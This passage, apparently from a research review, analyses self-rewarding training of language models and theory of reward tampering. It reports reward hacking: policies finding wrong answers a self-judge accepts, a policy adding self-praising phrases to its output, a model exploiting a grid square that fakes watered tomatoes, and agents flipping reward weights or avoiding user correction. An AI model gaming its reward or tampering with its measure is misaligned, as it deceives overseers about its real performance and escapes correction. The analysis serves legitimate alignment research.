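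Every run had the same number of steps, so the length of training alone cannot explain the difference. Repetition of the data cannot explain it either, since the model saw each of the 32 problems 600 times and most of the 16,384 only once. He and colleagues propose that a model can memorise answers to a few problems through small, local changes, whereas hundreds of problems force a change in its general behaviour. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model's KL divergence from its starting point was 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems.

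Shafayat and colleagues, who also found that training on 30 AIME problems was stable, offer a simpler explanation. Once all the samples for a problem agree, the problem stops contributing to the update. With 30 problems, this soon happens to all of them and training effectively stops. With thousands, there are always new problems on which the samples disagree, and eventually the easiest way to make them agree is to give the same answer to every problem. The low divergence on small sets is consistent with both explanations.

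If the second mechanism is the important one, the exception may not extend to confidence rewards. Two samples almost never have exactly the same self-certainty, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even tiny differences produce advantages of the usual size and training would not stop on its own. He et al. tested the effect of dataset size only with majority vote.

In the small-dataset runs, He and colleagues also trained on 32 problems where the majority answer was wrong and had more than 40 per cent of the votes. During training, the majority answer was correct on one or two problems at a few early steps and on none after step 100. Accuracy on the AIME and AMC problems still rose, and the model did not collapse. Since the rewards contained almost no information about which answers were right, the model must have gained from something that carries over between problems, perhaps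 better formatting or sharpening on test problems where its confidence was well placed.

This makes adapting to a small, fixed set of unlabelled problems the safest use of majority vote for a developer. He et al. trained on the 40 AMC problems and saw accuracy rise and then level off, both on those problems and on the AIME. However, the gain over simply taking a vote can be modest. Shafayat et al. compared a vote among 32 answers before and after such training and found a noticeable but limited improvement.

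### The collapse step as a predictor

Some models train for far longer than others before they fail. In He and colleagues' runs with majority vote, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A Qwen2.5 model already trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, kept its reward accuracy above 80 per cent throughout. Reward accuracy is the share of answers whose majority-vote reward matches the reward they would get if graded against the correct answer. He and colleagues propose choosing which model to train by its model collapse step, the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1 per cent.

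For seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, He and colleagues compared the step at which each model collapsed with how much it gained on the 2024 AIME from ordinary training on correct answers. Models that collapsed later gained more. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the usual low-compute method, which compares a model's chance of solving a problem in 256 attempts with its chance in one. It can also be quick to measure, because settings that hasten collapse left the ranking of the models largely unchanged. With such settings, the seven models collapsed after between 14 and 195 steps, 662 in total, which He and colleagues estimated took less than a fifth of the compute of full training.

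They also say the method needs no correct answers, but that does not follow from their definition, since reward accuracy compares the majority-vote reward with the true one. A developer without labels would have to use a substitute, such as a sudden jump in the reward, and check that it gives the same ranking.

Seven models is a small sample, and model size may confound the comparison. He and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B collapsed well before Qwen3-1.7B, and that an 8-billion-parameter model collapsed about 40 steps before a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. They suggest that larger models learn the errors in the reward faster. If so, ranking models by collapse step might place a capable large model below a weaker small one, and it would be safer to compare only models of similar size.

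### Selective internal feedback

Lu and colleagues kept self-certainty as the reward but tried to use it only when the evidence was broad. Their method, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), ranks an answer's tokens from most to least certain and averages self-certainty within each of ten windows spread along this ranking, rather than over the whole answer. One answer beats another if its average is higher in at least eight windows. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other eligible answers to the same problem, and 0 otherwise. Answers shorter than 550 tokens are ineligible, and the program skips any problem whose eligible answers all earn the same reward.

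The figures below are average accuracy, in per cent, over 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. SIF was measured at the end of training, and the other methods at the checkpoint that did best on validation problems, which gives those methods an advantage.

| Reward in training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
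| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| SIF | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| Correct answers | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

SIF beat Intuitor on all three models and majority vote on two. It also beat training on correct answers on both Qwen models. That result warrants some suspicion, because a reward computed from the model's own confidence can hardly contain more information about correctness than the correct answers do. Part of the advantage must therefore come from something else in the set-up. Excluding short answers may account for some of it, but when Lu and colleagues added only that rule to Intuitor, final accuracy rose only from 62.7 to 65.2 per cent, compared with 72.7 for SIF.

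Other comparisons help show which parts of the method matter. A run that gave a reward of 1 to the two most confident answers, without the windows or the filtering, peaked at 75.9 per cent on the validation problems and then fell to 6.1. Another run, which kept Intuitor's reward but randomly discarded 40 per cent of the answers, ended at 15.1. In a shorter experiment on unlabelled test problems, removing the comparison across windows lowered the score by only half a percentage point on average, while removing the comparison with several other answers lowered it by 1.8. The windows, the most original part of the method, therefore seem to contribute least.

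SIF slows the decline but may not stop it. The share of correct answers in its training batches rose from 60.6 per cent early in training to 75.2 per cent in the middle, then slipped to 71.1 per cent at the end. Intuitor's share fell from 68.6 to 24.6 per cent between the middle and the end. SIF also lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 88.1 to 83.6 per cent, though it improved results on most of the harder benchmarks.

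### Explanations for the decline

According to He and colleagues, training collapses mainly because the model is poorly calibrated at the start, meaning its confidence does not match correctness. Their single-problem runs support this, and so does an experiment in which Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. Training stayed stable for three passes and reached about the same accuracy as training with correct answers on the full set. The method also worked when they chose the easy problems without labels, by the size of the majority.

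Calibration alone can't explain the collapse. Random subsets of 32 and 512 problems have the same calibration on average, but only training on the larger ones led to collapse. The model was about as badly calibrated as possible on the 32 problems with wrong majority answers, yet training on them was harmless. Calibration probably has more effect on how soon a model trained on a large dataset declines than on whether it does.

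Zhang and colleagues blame the loss of entropy. As a model becomes more certain, it uses fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a recheck of an earlier step. On Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps of training on self-certainty. A moderate fall could help by stopping the model from going back and forth until it runs out of space, but a larger one could hurt by making it accept its first idea.

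This is plausible for some failures, but several observations count against it as a general explanation. In He and colleagues' runs, base models started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned versions and collapsed sooner. Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model wrote high-entropy gibberish. When Lu and colleagues left out answers whose entropy was too low, final accuracy was slightly lower than with plain Intuitor. The Intuitor model that got the divisors of 284 wrong late in training had checked its list repeatedly. Entropy at the start may well predict how much a model gains early, as the blending experiment suggests, without causing its later failure.

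Training length also matters, because a short experiment can end before the decline begins. Zhao and colleagues' main runs covered about 7,400 problems, one pass through their data. Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked on DAPO after roughly 6,400 to 9,600 problems. He and colleagues' most stable run lasted for about 64,000 problems. These models and settings differ too much to give a common threshold, but stable training over a single pass is weak evidence about what would happen over the next few. Longer training does the most damage when the model keeps getting new problems, as the small-dataset runs show.

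All of this evidence comes from small models, most with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The largest have 14 billion and come from Zhao and colleagues, who leave models with hundreds of billions to future work. They also had trouble with larger models. Under the original settings, Qwen2.5-7B solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one, and training made this worse. Training became stable only after they simplified the instructions, lowered the learning rate and sampled more answers. He and colleagues also found that larger models collapsed sooner. These results give little reason to assume that scale will solve the problem, although better calibration in stronger models might.

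The tasks are also narrow. Nearly all the training used mathematics problems with short, checkable answers. One exception is a 50-step run by Zhao and colleagues on programming problems, which did as well on LiveCodeBench as their mathematics run. Researchers chose such problems because they can measure accuracy on them, which is how they noticed the collapse. If the same training used essays or research plans, the reward would rise in the same way, but researchers would have no accuracy curve to compare it with.

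## Models that judge their own answers

Majority vote works only where a program can compare final answers, and a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether an essay or advice is good. For tasks like writing essays or giving advice, a developer can have the model grade its own answers in words. The grade can cover anything the developer can describe in a prompt, but it is only as reliable as the model's judgement, which training also changes.

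### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan and colleagues introduced the usual form of this method in 2024 with Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter open model from Meta. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. For the judging examples, they took requests for which people had ranked several answers and had a model score each answer with a short justification. They kept the judgements that put the answers in the same order as the people had. The resulting model, M₁, then entered a loop:

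1. A model writes new requests, imitating a few examples. In the main experiments a fixed copy of Llama 2-Chat did this, although the model in training could do it too.
2. The current model writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model grades each answer three times out of five, and the program averages the grades. The judging prompt awards a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
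4. The program pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and drops the request if their scores are equal.
5. Training on these pairs gives the next model, which writes and grades the answers in the next round.

The training method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs only the order of the two answers and not their scores. For a request x with preferred answer w and rejected answer l, it minimizes

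−log σ( β log [π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x)] − β log [π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x)] ),

where π_ref is a reference policy, β is a constant (0.1 here) and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. A judge that is equally generous to both answers therefore does no harm, but a judge that puts them in the wrong order does.

M₁ grades every answer that M₂ learns from, so the measure is fixed within a round and changes only between rounds. This makes the loop a case of the repeated retraining studied in performative prediction. The training pairs contain answers but no grades, so training does not directly reward the model for grading generously, whereas it can when the grade is part of the rewarded output.

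### Results on Llama 2 70B

M₁ was trained only on examples that people wrote or ranked. Two rounds of self-rewarding then produced M₂ and M₃, using 3,964 and 6,942 pairs respectively.

| Measurement | Standard | M₁ | M₂ | M₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (%) | GPT-4's preference | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | GPT-4's grade | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Accuracy as a judge (%) | Human rankings | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
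| Grade-school mathematics (%) | Known answers | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| Factual questions (%) | Known answers | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |
| Average answer length | Count | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares the model's answers to 805 everyday requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate doubled, and in direct comparisons GPT-4 chose M₃'s answer over M₂'s on 47.7 per cent of requests and M₂'s on only 12.5 per cent. The human evaluation covered only 50 requests. Yuan and colleagues compared the answers themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found that each later model beat an ordinary fine-tuned model by a wider margin.

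The answers also became more than twice as long, and evaluators tend to rate longer answers more highly. Accuracy fell slightly on the two tests in the table that have known answers. Yuan and colleagues think this happened because the training requests had little to do with such tests. That is plausible, but it means self-rewarding led GPT-4 to judge the answers more favourably without making the model more knowledgeable. The loop also relied on outside judgement, because Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, compared successive checkpoints to decide when to stop training.

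As a judge, a model trained only on the human-written answers agreed with human rankings 65.1 per cent of the time. Adding the judging examples raised agreement to 78.7 per cent, and two rounds of self-rewarding added three more points. Most of the judge's skill therefore came from human rankings, but the model gained the last three points without new judging examples.

### Why a judge can improve or get worse

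Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model which gets better at following instructions also gets better at following instructions to judge. The wording of those instructions matters too. When they replaced their additive scale with one that described five quality levels as multiple-choice options, the accuracy of the model without judge training dropped from 65.1 to 26.6 per cent. A judge may also do well because checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing it. For example, anyone can check a factorization by multiplying the factors.

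The main danger is that the model makes the same mistakes when it judges an answer as when it writes one. A model that has learned the wrong date for a treaty will probably write that date and then mark it as correct. Averaging several judgements does not help, since they all contain the error.

A judge's biases also cause problems. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists biases towards long answers, answers in a particular position, and models similar to the judge. In a self-rewarding loop, both answers come from the same model, so a general bias towards its own style would mostly cancel out. But if the judge favours whichever answer is more typical of that style, each round will make the style more pronounced.

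Separate judges have these biases too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and still found biases towards length, flattery, overconfidence and particular models' styles. A policy can learn to exploit such biases. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which concerns models that predict how a software environment will respond, reports that the policy could raise its score by adding phrases that praised its own prediction.

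Length bias can make a loop look more successful than it is. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, applied plain self-rewarding to Mistral-7B-Instruct. After three rounds, its AlpacaEval win rate had risen from 16.1 to 28.4 per cent, while its answers had grown from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the advantage of longer answers, rose from 23.5 to 26.7 per cent in the first round and then fell to 24.0. Nearly all the apparent progress after the first round came from longer answers. Nobody has published the same correction for the results from the much larger Llama 2 70B, where the answers grew even more.

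A judge can also stop distinguishing between answers. If most grades are close to five, the order of two answers depends largely on chance. Suppose repeated grades for one answer have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the better of two answers deserves 0.1 points more. With three grades per answer, the worse answer gets the higher average about 40 per cent of the time. With 11 grades, this still happens about 32 per cent of the time.

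### Judging the judgements

In the original loop, the judging improves only as a side effect. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, trained it directly by giving the model a third role, the meta-judge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers to each request and judged each answer 11 times. For the answer whose scores varied most, the model compared its judgements in pairs and chose which one applied the scoring criteria more accurately. The researchers turned these choices into ratings, much like those of chess players, and used the highest- and lowest-rated judgements as a DPO pair. To discourage long answers, they also preferred the shortest answer among those with nearly the top score and rejected the longest among those with nearly the bottom score.

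After four rounds, the length-controlled win rate had risen from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent. Self-rewarding with a similar length rule but no meta-judge reached 35.5 per cent, so about three quarters of the gain did not depend on training the judge. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult requests, the scores were 29.1 per cent with the meta-judge and 27.3 per cent without it, with overlapping confidence intervals. GPT-4 evaluated the answers in both tests.

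Even so, the model's own judgements were not obviously worse than an outside model's. When Wu and colleagues used Starling-RM-34B, a separate reward model, to choose the answer pairs, the win rate after the first round was 24.6 per cent, compared with 27.9 per cent when the model judged its own answers. They suspect that the outside model also had a length bias.

The meta-judge deteriorated quickly. It chose the judgement with the higher score 63 per cent of the time before training and 98 per cent after one round. Training on those choices taught the judge to give higher scores. To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues had the successive judges grade answers from the original model. The average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five after two rounds. Since the model producing the answers stayed the same, the whole rise came from changes in the judge.

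The instructions called for whole points, but the judge began to award grades such as 4.75 and 4.9, which kept some separation between answers. But the meta-judge also became strongly biased towards whichever judgement came first. When two judgements had equal scores, it chose the first 48 per cent of the time before training and 88 per cent after one round. Wu and colleagues trained the judge in only the first two rounds and trained only answers in the last two.

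### Judging one step at a time

A single grade for a long mathematical solution is particularly unreliable. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's scores for whole solutions agreed with human evaluation 32 per cent of the time, while its comparisons between two possible next steps agreed 88 per cent of the time. They therefore trained the model on its own comparisons of individual steps. The model writes six candidates for the next step and compares them in pairs. The candidate with the most wins becomes the next step, and the best and worst candidates form a preference pair for DPO.

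Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math and measured accuracy against known answers. After three rounds, average accuracy across six benchmarks rose from 51.3 to 55.7 per cent for the smaller model and from 55.9 to 60.6 for the larger. With whole-solution scoring, the smaller model gained 1.2 points and the larger lost 1.3.

The averages weight two small tests heavily. The larger model gained 10 points on the AIME (three problems) and 12.5 on the AMC (five problems), and those eight problems account for about four fifths of its average gain. The smaller model's improvement is more convincing because it also gained 3.8 points on the much larger MATH benchmark.

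The preference for length may have persisted in the form of longer steps. On MATH, the larger model's solutions went from 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average step length grew from 61 to 97. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's preferences as a judge.

### How much the judges improved

Three of these studies tracked how often the judge agreed with an outside standard, shown below as percentages. "Start" refers to the model after any initial training in judging and before any self-rewarding.

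| Model and method | Standard | Start | Best later round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, self-rewarding | Human rankings | 78.7 | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, self-rewarding with length rule | Human rankings | 63.2 | 64.1 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, meta-rewarding | Human rankings | 63.2 | 66.6 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by steps | Other models' labels | 92.8 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B, by steps | Other models' labels | 95.6 | 95.8 | 95.6 |

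Only the first judge finished clearly better than it started. Meta-rewarding produced a real but temporary improvement, and the step judges remained as good as their initial training had made them. That training relied heavily on other models. A reward model trained on step-by-step correctness labels selected the examples, and OpenAI's o1 wrote the judgements. The evidence that a model becomes a better judge simply by learning to answer better therefore comes mainly from one experiment with one model.

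The human rankings are also limited because they cover answers that people wrote. In the training loop, the judge grades the model's own answers, where shared errors and a bias toward its own style would appear. Wu and colleagues also tested their judges on answers from the original model, but they had no human rankings for these, so they used GPT-4 as the standard. GPT-4 agreed with the meta-rewarding judge's choice of best and worst answers 64.5 per cent of the time after four rounds, and with the plain self-rewarding judge's choice 64.4 per cent of the time.

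### Agreement between two internal signals

DPO gives a model a second way to rank answers. Its loss treats β log(π/π_ref) as a reward, so after training a developer can calculate this reward for any answer and compare it with the model's written judgement. Zhou and colleagues did this for Mistral-7B over three rounds of self-rewarding. The two rankings differed on between 48 and 53 per cent of pairs, about as often as expected by chance, possibly because the written judgements were right only about half the time on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences.

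Zhou and colleagues' remedy was to train the two signals to agree. If one signal was confident about a pair, the loss pulled the other towards it, and an entropy term stopped both from settling on 50 per cent. They then ran DPO only on the pairs where the signals agreed. They also averaged over two judging prompts and both orders of the answers, and subtracted a penalty for length.

With this method, Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8 to 24.9 per cent. Plain self-rewarding left it at 10.7, and training with a strong outside reward model raised it to 15.9. On RewardBench, the model's preferences were more accurate where the two signals agreed than those from either signal alone.

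But both signals come from the same parameters, and DPO trains one on labels that the other produced, so an error in one can easily spread to the other. The agreement loss accounts for only part of the gain. In the last round the win rate rose from 18.5 to 24.9 per cent, and it reached 22.7 per cent without that loss. Scores on grade-school mathematics stayed at about 36 per cent throughout. As with meta-rewarding, the improvement is in how often GPT-4 prefers the answers.

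### Tasks where checking is easier than solving

In the Countdown puzzle, the player must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. To make 26 from 3, 5 and 7, the player has to search for a combination such as 3 × 7 + 5, but checking it takes a single calculation. If a model can check such answers better than it can find them, it could learn from its own judgments.

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on rewards from a fixed copy of the model, a method known as RLSR. The copy read the problem and the final answer, without the reasoning, and returned "correct" or "incorrect" as the reward. A separate program evaluated the expressions to track the true results.

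Simonds and colleagues tried four judging prompts. With each of them, the judge rejected almost all wrong answers early in training. With three of the prompts, the policy then found wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the reward stopped tracking true performance. This did not happen with the most explicit prompt, and the model improved by about 20 per cent over the baseline, roughly as much as a model that learned from the program's verdicts. Freezing the judge did not prevent the failures with the other three prompts. The successful run also depended partly on outside checks, because Simonds and colleagues had revised the prompt to reduce false acceptances, and counting those requires knowing which answers are wrong.

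A model can improve even with an imperfect judge. On simple integration problems, one improved even though the judge wrongly accepted about 10 per cent of incorrect answers and wrongly rejected about 10 per cent of correct ones. As with majority vote, random errors only weaken the update, in this case to about 80 per cent of its expected strength. An error that the policy can find and repeat, however, changes the update's direction, and the rate of false acceptances rose gradually during training.

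In a more ambitious test, the model trained on 9,000 model-generated integration problems, again with a fixed copy as judge. It scored 43 per cent on the qualifying exam of the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, compared with 42 per cent for GPT-4o. Simonds and colleagues report this as an 8 per cent improvement, but the exam has only 20 problems, so the gain amounts to fewer than two problems. The model then stopped improving, probably because the judge could not improve.

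An experiment with a separate judge provided stronger evidence that checking answers is easier than producing them. GPT-4o graded the answers of another 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 50 per cent on the exam to GPT-4o's 42. Training on those grades raised the model's score to 67 per cent. GPT-4o was also harder to deceive and less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. It is therefore plausible that self-judging will become safer as models improve. But a stronger policy will also be better at finding a judge's weaknesses, and Simonds and colleagues leave open which ability grows faster.

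### Self-verification on Countdown

He and colleagues ran a similar Countdown experiment with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, using 4,000 puzzles for training and 1,000 for validation. The model wrote an expression, then judged in response to a second prompt whether the expression used each number exactly once and equalled the target. Both models reached higher accuracy with this judgment as the reward than with average log-probability. However, average log-probability was a weak baseline, since it had led to repetitive text in their mathematics runs.

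He and colleagues almost certainly used the model's own true-or-false verdict as the reward, and a program with access to the truth only measured how accurate that verdict was. One sentence in their paper could mean that the program computed the reward. But elsewhere they call the model's verdict the proxy reward used during training, and they trained a separate model on the program's verdicts for comparison. The reward was also often wrong, which would have been impossible if the program had supplied it. They do not specify whether the current model or a fixed copy gave the verdicts.

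Reward accuracy, the share of verdicts that matched the program's, fell around step 200 and then recovered to somewhat above 0.5. The true success rate kept rising. He and colleagues interpret the dip as the policy's attempt to exploit the judge and the recovery as a sign that the model was really learning to solve the puzzles.

The rising success rate supports the second claim. The recovery in reward accuracy is much weaker evidence that the judge resisted exploitation, because accuracy also depends on the share of answers that are right. For example, a lax judge might accept 90 per cent of right answers and 80 per cent of wrong ones. If 20 per cent of the answers are right, its accuracy is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. If 55 per cent are right, its accuracy rises to 0.585, even though it judges in the same way. The share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, which Simonds and colleagues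 tracked, would be a better test.

He et al. class self-verification as an external reward, together with compilers and proof checkers. But a compiler is equally reliable whichever model it checks, and a program that evaluates the expression would have been too. Here the model did the checking, and the result depended on the model and the prompt. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with a long, strict prompt but failed with a shorter one adapted from Simonds et al. An instruction-tuned model of the same size succeeded with both, improving from just over 60 per cent to more than 80.

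Self-verification is therefore better classed as a self-computed reward. The rule of the puzzle lies outside the model and determines whether an expression is right, regardless of the model's verdict. The rule makes judging easy and lets researchers catch the judge's mistakes, but it does not correct a wrong verdict during training. Simonds and colleagues propose letting a judge run code, which would move part of the check outside the model. The code would compute 3 × 7 + 5, but the model would still decide what to enter and whether to accept the answer.

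## When changing the reward pays better than doing the task

Training can make a model a more lenient judge of its own work in two ways. The first is drift, in which the model's judgements shift as a side effect of training that changes its answers. The second is an incentive, in which a lenient judgement may raise the reward more than a better answer would, so training favours leniency directly. Drift can also make the judge stricter, but an incentive pushes towards leniency until the reward reaches its maximum.

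### Present, hidden and revealed incentives

An incentive can exist without the training algorithm responding to it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can make their own future data easier. In the paper's terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. A present incentive is revealed if the learner would adopt the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden if not.

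In one test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward but takes 1 from the next, so constant cooperation earns 0 per round and constant defection earns −0.5. They first trained the agent with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, counting only the current reward. The agent defected, so it did not act on the incentive to improve its future conditions. They then trained a population of agents in parallel, repeatedly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the agents often cooperated, although each agent's updates were still based only on the current reward.

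Suppose a model grades its own answers, using its current parameters and a separate prompt, and training updates it only on the answers. Its reward would rise if it graded everything more generously. But the same grader scores every answer in a group, and no answer's reward reflects how training on that answer will later change the grader. Training therefore doesn't act on the incentive to grade generously, and the grading changes only as an undirected side effect of training on the answers.

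Selection between models can reveal an incentive to change the reward. A developer who trains twenty models that grade themselves and copies those with the highest grades is selecting for lenient graders. Choosing a learning rate or a checkpoint by the same grades does this on a smaller scale. The incentive can also appear without selection, even when the agent counts only its current reward. In three of five runs of ordinary Q-learning, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Its previous and current moves usually matched, so cooperating seemed to go with better rewards.

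Majority vote is a mixed case because each answer is scored against the majority and also counts toward it. If six answers are split three to three, the seventh determines the majority and earns the reward whichever side it matches.

### Tampering with the function or with its input

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to work out when an agent has a reason to interfere with its reward. These diagrams include the agent's decisions, its rewards and everything else relevant, with arrows showing what may affect what and what the agent knows when it decides. Changing something can bring the agent reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. A diagram can therefore rule out a reason to interfere, but it can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only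 that an effect is possible.

In one example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds. The reward is one weight times the number of diamonds in the area plus another weight times the number of rocks, and each weight is either +1 or −1. At the start, the weights wrongly favour rocks. They switch to the intended values when the agent visits the user's square, but the agent can also flip each weight itself by standing on a particular square. An agent that maximizes its total reward sets both weights to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds, because this earns more reward than collecting diamonds as the user intended.

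That agent tampers with the reward function, but an agent can instead tamper with the function's input. In another version of the grid, the function counts the diamonds that the agent's camera shows. The agent can in effect stick pictures of diamonds to the lens, so that the function works as designed but on false information.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave current language models text versions of similar grids. In one, the agent waters tomatoes, and a certain square makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini scored 13.26 on the reward it could observe but 3.41 on a hidden score for tomatoes actually watered, whereas Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. The prompts did not explain the task, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-5-mini knew it was exploiting anything. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen models on some of the other grids,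 the observed reward rose but the hidden score did not.

When a model that grades itself gives itself full marks, the kind of tampering depends on what counts as the reward function. If the reward function is only the line of code that reads the grade, the model is feeding false input to an unchanged function. If the function also includes the model's judging, the model is changing the function. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition depends on this choice, which matters in practice because the two kinds of tampering have different remedies.

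### Judging future plans by today's reward function

The main remedy for function tampering is to have the agent judge every future state by the reward function it has now. At time k the agent maximizes

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), summed over future times t,

where S_t is the state and Θ_k the current reward parameters. An ordinary agent would use Θ_t, the parameters in force when each state arrives. With Θ_k, flipping a weight tomorrow gains nothing, because today's weights score tomorrow's objects.

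The agent will still try to protect its reward function if it foresees that a changed function would make it act differently later. In the grid, such an agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as though it would follow its current function forever. This agent doesn't avoid the user or change the weights, so the user can correct its reward function, and it then collects diamonds.

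Training with a stop-gradient works much like this last agent, because it ignores how a step will change the scoring. This removes the incentive to change the measure but does not stop the measure from drifting.

The guarantees in the paper rest on three assumptions:

- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- It is uninformative, so that knowing it does not help to predict the next state once the action is known.
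- It is state-based, so that the reward for a future state does not depend on which reward function is in force by then.

A language model that answers prompts from a fixed list can easily meet the first two conditions, because its parameters only write answers and score them. The third holds if a saved copy of the model does the scoring, but not if the model being trained does. A more basic problem is that the diagram represents the reward function and the agent's decisions separately. When the same parameters determine both, a model could keep its reward function unchanged only if it stopped learning altogether.

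Scoring future outcomes with the current reward function also doesn't help when the model writes its own grade as part of its output. The current function takes the reward from that grade, so it would still give full marks to any future text that ends in full marks.

To address input tampering, Everitt and colleagues discuss rewarding the agent based on its beliefs about the world instead of its camera image. An agent that has covered its lens with a picture of a diamond can still believe that no diamond is there, so it gets no reward for the picture. Although this reward depends on the agent's own beliefs, those beliefs come from a model trained to predict observations, and the agent must have no reason to alter that model. A confidence reward lacks this separation, because training changes the beliefs themselves in whatever direction raises the reward.

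### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Many developers want the measure to improve during training, so the reward function itself has to be learned. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) ask when an agent can learn its reward function while pursuing it, without steering the result of the learning. They describe a learning process as a rule that gives the probability of each reward function R after each complete history h of actions and observations.

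A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment settle which reward function is right, and the agent's history serves only as evidence about those facts. A process is unriggable if the agent cannot shift the result on average. That is, the expected reward function

Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R

is the same for every policy π, and this also holds from any later point in the history onwards. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse can fail.

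In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its reward function. The banker function B pays 10 and the doctor function D pays 1, because success as a banker is easier. Whether the child can steer the outcome depends on what it believes about its parents:

| The child's belief | Expected function after asking the mother | After asking the father | Result |
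|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | ½B + ½D | ½B + ½D | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | ½B + ½D | ½B + ½D | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | B | D | Riggable |

In the middle row, the averages match, but the parents may disagree. When they do, the answer depends on which parent the child asks, and no fact about the world makes one career right. Armstrong and colleagues built a small grid in which the father stands nearer than the mother. The agent learns to ask the father and expects a reward of 5.2. If the mother's answer is correct, the agent's actual reward averages 2.45.

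A riggable process can even lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under either reward function. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both functions. The child in the bottom row still asks her, because it would get 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 after asking the father. An agent may also avoid learning. In a grid where both parents are certain to say doctor, the agent asks neither, keeps giving the two careers equal weight and goes for the banker's money. It scores 4.9 by its own estimate but −0.1 under the doctor function.

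These definitions apply to a live self-computed reward if we treat a whole training run as one history and the final scoring rule as the reward function it learns. With a majority vote over a very large number of samples, the final rule rewards whichever answer the model gives more than half the time. The expected rule therefore depends entirely on the policy, as in the bottom row of the table. The log-probability reward is also riggable, because its scoring rule is the logarithm of the policy. For a live written grade, the effects of different answers on the grader could in principle cancel on average, but nothing in the training ensures that they do.

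A model cannot influence a frozen measure, because the scoring rule is fixed before the model writes its first answer. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent told to maximize the reward written in an envelope an hour ago, which it cannot influence. If the agent is instead told to maximize whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the note itself. To fix this, they propose telling the agent to maximize what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on. For a self-grading model, that amounts to the grades its untrained copy would have given.

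The drawback is that someone has to get the rule right in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Being unriggable or uninfluenceable also doesn't make a process accurate, since a frozen judge that prefers wrong answers is still uninfluenceable.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

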